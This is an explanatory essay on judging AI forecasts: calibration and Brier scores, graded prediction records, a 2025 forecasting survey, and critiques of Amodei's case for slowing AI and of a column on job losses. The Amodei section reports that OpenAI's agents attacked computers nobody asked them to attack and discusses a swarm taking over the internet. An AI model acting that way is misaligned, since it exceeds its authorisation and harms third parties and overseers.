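| 80% for five, of which four happen, and 40% for five, of which two happen | Yes | 0.20 |

The forecasters in the last two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but the last one has a better score because they could partly tell which events would happen. Someone who says 60% about everything is well calibrated here but doesn't help a reader decide which of the ten predictions to act on.

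Ten predictions is a small sample, but getting only six right would still be fairly strong evidence that the columnist is overconfident. If each prediction had a 90% chance of coming true and they were independent, she would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time. But predictions about AI often aren't independent. If all ten assumed that a new model would arrive in March and it came in November, that one mistake could account for all four failures.

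Brier scores for different sets of questions aren't comparable. If a forecaster answers only questions about events that happen one time in twenty, she can score 0.0475 by always saying 5%, without knowing which events are more likely. Someone with a worse score, such as 0.20, on hard questions may know much more.

### Who does the grading?

Most public predictions about AI come without probabilities, so people usually count hits and misses. The result can depend heavily on the scoring rules and who applies them. Investigations Ray Kurzweil commissioned found that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 (94%) were right. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues had put the figure at 42%.

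The volunteers assessed the predictions in random order and were fairly generous, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. The 42% success rate falls to 27% if "weakly true" predictions don't count, and rises to 48% if the predictions they couldn't classify are left out. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing deserved more attention than his personal judgement, because his grading of himself suggested that he didn't make good use of feedback.

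The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions too, but under stricter rules. Each prediction names an event or threshold that people can check within about a year. The authors never edit the wording, and they publish a reason for each verdict. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is 48% if only hits count, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. For the ten 2025 predictions, half credit raises the score from 20% to 45%, because five were only partly right.

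How good a 48% success rate is depends on how likely the predicted events were and how strictly the predictions were graded. The report says that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and that it could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. It also counts predictions that come true late as misses. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this wrong in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The rule is sensible for predictions with a deadline, but someone interested mainly in the direction of events would learn more from this prediction than its grade suggests.

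The vaguer a claim is, the more its score depends on the grader's judgment. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In a scorecard compiled two years later, the grader rated three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as still open and two as too early to judge. The grader marked the prediction that open-source AI would fade as wrong because free models were only a few months behind the best commercial ones, but admitted that a narrower version, in which the best models stay private, was still true. The predictions about AGI and superintelligence, which were the reason most people read the essay, did not yet have a result.

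The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It first estimated progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. At those rates, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would take about 37 or 32 months. These estimates are more informative than calling the scenario right or wrong, but they average over many measures, so a particular milestone could still come much sooner or later than they suggest.

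### The 2025 survey

An independent survey with fixed questions avoids some of these problems. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom had some professional or academic experience of AI. They weren't typical of the public or even of AI researchers, since half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

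| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult maths | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
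| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Flaws in the test may partly explain that miss. OpenAI's later audit found so many faulty problems that a system could hardly have scored more than 84% without prior knowledge of the answers.

The survey's respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They predicted about half the revenue that the companies earned, though the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. Even tripling a better starting figure, $6.4 billion, would have led them to predict only $19.2 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

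The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official ratings of the risks from its own models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But three questions are too few to judge anyone's accuracy. OpenAI removed a fourth risk, persuasion, from its framework before the year ended.

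Timing may have made some forecasts look better than they were. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered after that had a much easier question. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, had answered about a week before the announcement and still came third out of the 421. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about nearly every test except FrontierMath and had "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of about $17 billion.

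### Cautious forecasts that failed

Other groups of forecasters have badly underestimated AI. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best AI score a year later on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. Their median forecast was about 13%, but the best score was about 50%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

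The experts did slightly better than the superforecasters on that question. This is some reason to take them more seriously about the pace of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to accept their higher estimate of extinction risk, which also depends on how AI systems will behave and how governments will react.

A good record in one field may not carry over to another. By early 2023, more than twenty of the economist Bryan Caplan's public bets had been settled, and he had won them all. That January, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, he bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams before 2029. Within three months GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan said he expected to lose. He had won many of his earlier bets by assuming that things would change less than enthusiasts expected, but that assumption misled him about AI.

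AI doesn't always beat expectations. Cotra and the median forecaster were both too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, and the Dartmouth organisers were too optimistic by decades. A reader who adds a few years of progress to every forecast because experts underestimated AI in 2021 is also extrapolating from selected past cases.

### From one year to twenty

The most accurate forecasters of next year's AI may not be the best at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to outperform workers at everything by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's long-range view. A forecaster can extend a trend in test scores by a year without knowing what will replace that trend in ten years, or whether the tests measure what employers need.

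Intermediate predictions would help, especially if they differed between the two groups. Some of Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 could serve this purpose. She named five tasks that AI couldn't yet do but that she thought it probably could by then, such as organising a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. She gave each task about an 80% chance, so she expected four of the five predictions to come true. This makes her calibration easy to check, although people could disagree about whether AI had done some of the tasks, such as making a game as good as the "trashiest" ones on sale.

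Her median forecast for the longest METR time horizon was 24 hours, but METR may not be able to tell whether she was right, since it already had no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. She had put a 20% chance on the horizon becoming too long for METR to measure accurately.

You can learn almost nothing about a forecaster from one year's results on rare events. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, while a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001. That difference is tiny compared with the 0.36 either forecaster would get for giving 60% to something that didn't happen. Even if such an event really had a 10% chance every year, the chance of ten years passing without it would be 35%, and someone who had correctly said 10% each year could look like an alarmist the whole time.

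## What separates a well-supported forecast from a rhetorical one?

Most people who make public predictions about AI have no scored track record, and a forecaster with a good one can still publish a bad argument. Readers often have only the text to judge by, and they can ask seven questions about it.

| Question | A text passes if | A text fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the target? | It names a quantity, a population and a date | It says AI will "transform accounting" |
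| Are the premises on the page? | A reader can list the steps from reasons to conclusion | The reader has to supply the step from a test score to lost jobs |
| Does evidence support the premises that matter? | The most doubtful step gets the most evidence | It cites ten sources on AI's progress and none on what firms will do |
| Does the conclusion survive reasonable changes to the premises? | The author shows results for several assumptions | A small change moves the date by a decade, but the author gives one date |
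| Does the author answer the best rival explanation? | Supporters of the rival would recognise it, and the author says what counts against it | The author answers only the silliest critics |
| Does confidence match support? | Weak evidence leads to "perhaps" or a wide range | One good year leads to "inevitably" |
| Does the author say what would change her mind? | She names something that could happen soon | She says only that time will tell |

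A forecast that fails most of these questions is rhetorical, though its conclusion may still be true. Such a forecast persuades through vivid wording or the author's fame, and would persuade just as well if the evidence were different.

Evidence for a forecast's most doubtful step matters more than a statement of what would change the forecaster's mind, though that statement is useful too. If a forecaster predicts that AI will reduce the number of accountants but has no evidence that better software leads to fewer accountants, her forecast has little support, even if she names a dozen ways to test it.

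Many texts answer a question only in part. Mint's *Yes, AI will impact jobs. No, you don’t need to panic*, an opinion piece from early 2026, tells readers to bet on history repeating itself until they see "persistent, continual job losses over a long period of time" across the whole economy. This answers the last question but doesn't specify how many jobs or years. Readers who waited for everyone to agree that the condition had been met would also start preparing rather late.

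Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, gives no probabilities but makes predictions that could test this view. Forecasters seldom turn down evidence in their favour, but when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 won them new supporters, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned these readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they might have misunderstood the thesis. It is mainly about how fast people and institutions change, so one weak model does little to support it.

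### Showing where a claim comes from

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, described a way of writing he called reasoning transparency, in which writers say which considerations matter most to their conclusion, how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support they have for it. The columnist could write, "I'm about 60% confident that firms will employ fewer accountants in 2028, mostly because four firms told me they had stopped hiring. I haven't checked the national figures." A reader then knows where to look for a mistake. A long list of references can hide this information, because the reader can't tell which ones the author relied on or read closely.

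Published code does this for calculations. titotal could find the faulty part of the *AI 2027* model because its authors had released the program.

In a conditional forecast, an author gives the predicted event a separate probability for each way an important uncertainty might turn out. Suppose the columnist gives a 70% chance of fewer accountants by 2028 if the law changes to let software sign off accounts, a 20% chance if it doesn't, and a 30% chance that the law changes. Her overall forecast is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 35%. Someone who disagrees only about the law can change the 30% and keep the other two estimates. The drawback is that if the law stays the same, nobody can test the 70% estimate.

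A conditional forecast is less useful without a probability. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, that if trends continue and nobody slows down, we might see superintelligent AI researchers within a year. He added, "We also might not." He is honest about his uncertainty, but no outcome could count against his forecast.

A bet makes both sides agree on what would settle the matter. Nobody can collect on a bet after the end of the world, so in 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. The odds in a bet still aren't a reliable guide to what people believe. A bettor may just want the money now, and Yudkowsky joked that he was trying to put Caplan's habit of winning bets to good use.

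### Finding the fact on which people differ

Two people can argue about AI for years without discovering what they disagree about. It helps to look for a crux, a claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. The most useful crux is one that both sides share and can check.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, proposes one for the whole debate over whether AI is a normal technology, namely whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, but better. If it will, he thinks it almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. But that step needs further premises about cost, the law and whether customers will want a human being. The economist Charles Jones, as Conversable Economist (2026) reports, accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly and still expects only a modest effect on economic growth for a decade or two. His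 disagreement with theahura must be at least partly about what happens after AI becomes capable.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens identifies a different point of disagreement. She accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of inferring that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects will be gradual, though a gradual change can still be unprecedented. If she is right, evidence about speed can't settle the argument, and both sides have to say which differences between AI and electricity would matter.

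People can also work through a disagreement in small pieces. In October 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu posted a question about AI each day for a week. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) answered each of them in turn. The first was whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", by which Acemoglu means that companies may be training impressive systems that lack the broad, well-adapted intelligence of living things. Acemoglu explained that the answer affects which dangers to watch for and which rules to adopt. To make the question a checkable crux, he or Gans would still have to name something an AI system would do under one description but not the other.

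### Do these practices make forecasts more accurate?

Some of these practices help a little with questions whose answers can soon be checked. In 1980 the psychologists Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had volunteers choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and say how confident they were. Volunteers who first wrote down a reason why they might be wrong were less overconfident, but writing down a reason why they were right made no difference. In a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training, in skills such as choosing reference classes, improved people's scores by 6% to 11%.

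In a 1999 review of many experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to explain their views in public makes people more self-critical mainly when they don't know what their audience thinks and haven't yet committed to a position. People who have already taken a position, as well-known commentators on AI usually have, tend to defend it.

Bets may be useful even without real money at stake. Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared two markets in which people predicted American football games, one with real money and one with play money, and found them about equally accurate. Identifying the questions a disagreement depends on doesn't guarantee agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute had AI sceptics and people worried about AI look for short-term questions that would bring their views closer, but even the best one could be expected to close only a small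 part of the gap.

None of this research shows that transparency makes people better at predicting human-level AI, and finding out would take decades. The argument for transparency is that it helps readers find mistakes sooner. Without the *AI 2027* code, readers would have had only the original date and a feeling that it was too early.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training them. Companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, those in democratic countries would agree limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. With one missing step added, his argument runs like this:

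1. Since about the summer, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly because AI helps to build the next AI.
2. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.
3. In 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet.
4. (Unstated) By then, companies won't have cured this behaviour and defenders won't have caught up.
5. So such a swarm could soon do catastrophic damage.
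6. An extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk.
7. Companies can slow down together without losing America's lead.
8. So they should slow down.

The prediction in step 3 is only partly checkable. Amodei gives a period and an outcome, which is control of the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). But he says a swarm "could be capable" of this, so if this hasn't happened by September 2027, he can reply that a capable swarm existed and never tried.

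Amodei has good evidence for the first two premises. METR guesses that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and it investigated the swarm's attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Carelessness at OpenAI could also explain the attack, but Amodei points to similar, milder incidents elsewhere, including at his own company. He gives no evidence for the third premise. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow nearly threefold in six months and eightfold in a year, but he doesn't explain why that would be enough. The fourth premise could be false because defenders will have better AI too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called AI one of the best tools for defending against dangerous AI.

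Changing the premises affects Amodei's date more than his recommendation. If taking over the internet needed a 32-fold increase, the danger would arrive in 20 months, and an extra year of research would still be useful. But the recommendation depends heavily on the seventh premise. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January Amodei thought slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on. Neither of the developments that changed his mind affects whether they would. He wants to restrict China's access to chips (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind to overtake anyway. But a limit that included China would have to be verified, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to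 set AI's speed?* objects that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

Amodei's strongest argument is his explanation of what the extra time is for. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then, whereas today's models give them plenty to study. But he doesn't say how much a year of such study has reduced any risk, so "greatly reduce" goes beyond his evidence. For the 6 to 12 months, "It's my worry" expresses about the right level of confidence. He says what changed his mind, but not what would change it back. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but he didn't say what would lead it to that conclusion.

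Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. That is a good reason to ask who would set the limits, but it does not change the evidence for any of the premises.

Regular reruns of the summer's test on sealed-off computers would provide the most important evidence. Evaluators could publish how often each new model's agents attack other targets and how far they get. Amodei's fourth premise would look doubtful if attacks became rarer as models became more capable, while his case would be much stronger if attacks became more common and more successful.

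### A forecast that workers will keep their jobs

Semafor's *Why AI job losses will take longer than you think*, a signed column from around March 2026, points the other way. The writer compares AI with the automatic exchanges that replaced telephone operators. The argument needs two premises that the column leaves out:

1. Automatic exchanges could do operators' work long before companies let them.
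2. The jobs took at least six decades to disappear.
3. Operators lasted because of their service, knowledge and flexibility.
4. Such human qualities matter even more today.
5. (Unstated) Firms will replace people with AI about as slowly as telephone companies replaced operators.
6. (Unstated) While an occupation survives, the people in it keep their jobs.
7. So today's workers will mostly keep their jobs, though their children may not.

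Nobody can fully check this forecast for decades, because some of today's employees will still be working in the 2060s. The forecast is also vague, because "mostly" could mean 55% or 95%.

History supports the first two premises. About 340,000 Americans still connected calls by hand in the 1950s. The writer's evidence for the fourth is a personal habit of asking a human boss for advice that Claude could also give. The sixth premise was false even for telephone operators. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American cities whose exchanges became automatic between 1920 and 1940. A decade later, women who had been operators were more likely to be in worse-paid work or not working at all. Young women entering the job market found work about as often as before, because the number of other jobs had grown. The writer predicts the opposite, that today's workers will be safe and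 the next generation will be in trouble.

The conclusion also depends on the change taking sixty years. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, the last of the affected jobs would go in 2082, after nearly all of today's workers had retired. If the change took twenty years, the last jobs would go in 2042, when someone now aged 35 would be 51. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares AI with search engines and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. Telephone companies had to install new equipment in every exchange, while an accounting firm can buy AI over the internet, so the writer needs a reason to prefer the slower timeline.

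The column includes an opposing view from the economist Anton Korinek, who was "super worried" about major job losses that same year, but the writer doesn't answer him. The hedges "my bet" and "if history continues to repeat itself" fit the evidence, but "will mostly hang on to their jobs" claims more than the evidence supports. The writer also doesn't say what would change the forecast.

Others on this side use evidence about AI itself. The commentator Richard Hanania concedes that those who predicted rapid progress in AI were right, then asks where the growth and the job losses are. Three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, as the journalist Derek Thompson notes, American growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. Hanania's argument works only if large effects would be visible by now, which is doubtful because the effects of earlier technologies were delayed. When a critic pointed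 to the steep trends in AI test results, Hanania replied in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that such graphs can mislead and that he prefers market indicators to the opinions of people in the industry. But some market indicators count against him, since investors were expected to value Anthropic at over two trillion dollars. Mechanize, which has an interest in AI's success, sponsored his post, but this has as little bearing on his premises as Anthropic's share sale has on Amodei's.

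Researchers could test the forecast by following accountants employed in 2026 at firms that then adopt AI for most of their work. In 2029, they could compare the share who have lost their jobs or taken a pay cut with the share among accountants at other firms. If most had kept their jobs and avoided a pay cut, that would support the column's conclusion much better than the story about telephones does.

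### Polish and early warnings

These questions may somewhat favor people with the time and staff to produce a polished document. *AI 2027* had a faulty part despite its code, graphs and probabilities, and an engineer who writes one worried paragraph may be right. But the questions are about whether support exists, and the columnist answered several of them in three sentences about the four firms that had stopped hiring. To avoid being misled by polish, a reader can trace the most important premise to its source. In a well-presented but empty forecast, that source is usually another opinion.

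The objection that some warnings have to come before the evidence is harder to answer. A warning that a swarm of agents might seize the internet, for example, is only useful before it happens. The questions allow for this, because a warning can be tentative when its support is weak, and a small chance of a huge loss can justify a precaution. A forecaster can also name smaller events that should come first, such as those the rerun of the summer's test would provide. But some dangers might give no sign in advance. A warning about one of them will do badly on these questions even if it is true, and officials will have to decide on weak evidence.

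The same is true of warnings about the harm from delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If slowing AI delays a cure, nobody will be able to identify the people an earlier cure would have saved.

### Rigour for other people's conclusions

People can also demand rigour selectively. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei criticised some of the people most worried about AI for demanding extreme action without enough evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei applied this standard to only one side. Amodei later claimed that the right choices can make the risks "very small". That claim should meet the same standard, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts it.

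Accusing someone of a hidden assumption can be unfair. Amodei had used that phrase for the idea that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one goal. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that the idea was "actually a carefully argued conclusion". The argument may be wrong, but a critic has to show where.

Critics of the industry can be inconsistent too. INET, an economics institute, accuses the heads of AI companies of making "unfalsifiable predictions". Others mock Amodei because his prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code was false. Both complaints can be fair, but not about the same prediction, because a prediction that turned out false was falsifiable.

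Readers can check their own fairness by comparing the two forecasts about swarms and telephones. Amodei extrapolates mainly from one incident, and the Semafor writer from one technology. A reader who thinks only one of them has too little evidence should be able to say what makes the other better, apart from its conclusion. Lovely (2026) makes a similar point about trends in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*. Nobody knows when AI will stop improving. People who predict that it will keep improving are making an assumption, and so are people who predict that it will stop, as some did in 2022, a year before GPT-4, and again in late 2024.

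### "Prove, don't predict"

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the writer Freddie deBoer rejects predictions about AI altogether and says he will take extreme claims seriously only when someone can show him the effects now. He is right that many commentators offer no evidence for claims about the end of work, and that repeating a claim, however often, doesn't support it.

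But his rule doesn't help anyone who has to decide before the effects appear, and refusing to consider any prediction usually means assuming that things will stay as they are. deBoer says as much when he calls "tomorrow will be mostly like today" the safest assumption one can make. That is also a prediction, and though it is nearly always right about tomorrow, it is less reliable about twenty years from now. Even when it is the most likely outcome, it may not be the safest one to plan for, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

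Present facts can also go out of date quickly. Early in 2026, deBoer wrote that no serious person believed AI was producing most code. He cited no figures but was probably right. At the companies DX measures, AI's share of code was about a third in the first quarter and more than half in the second. Anyone who planned for the summer using only the facts available that winter would have been wrong about those companies.

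He breaks the rule himself in the same post by offering Scott Alexander a bet on AI's effects over the next three years. The bet commits him to a forecast that events can prove wrong, which most sceptics and enthusiasts haven't done.
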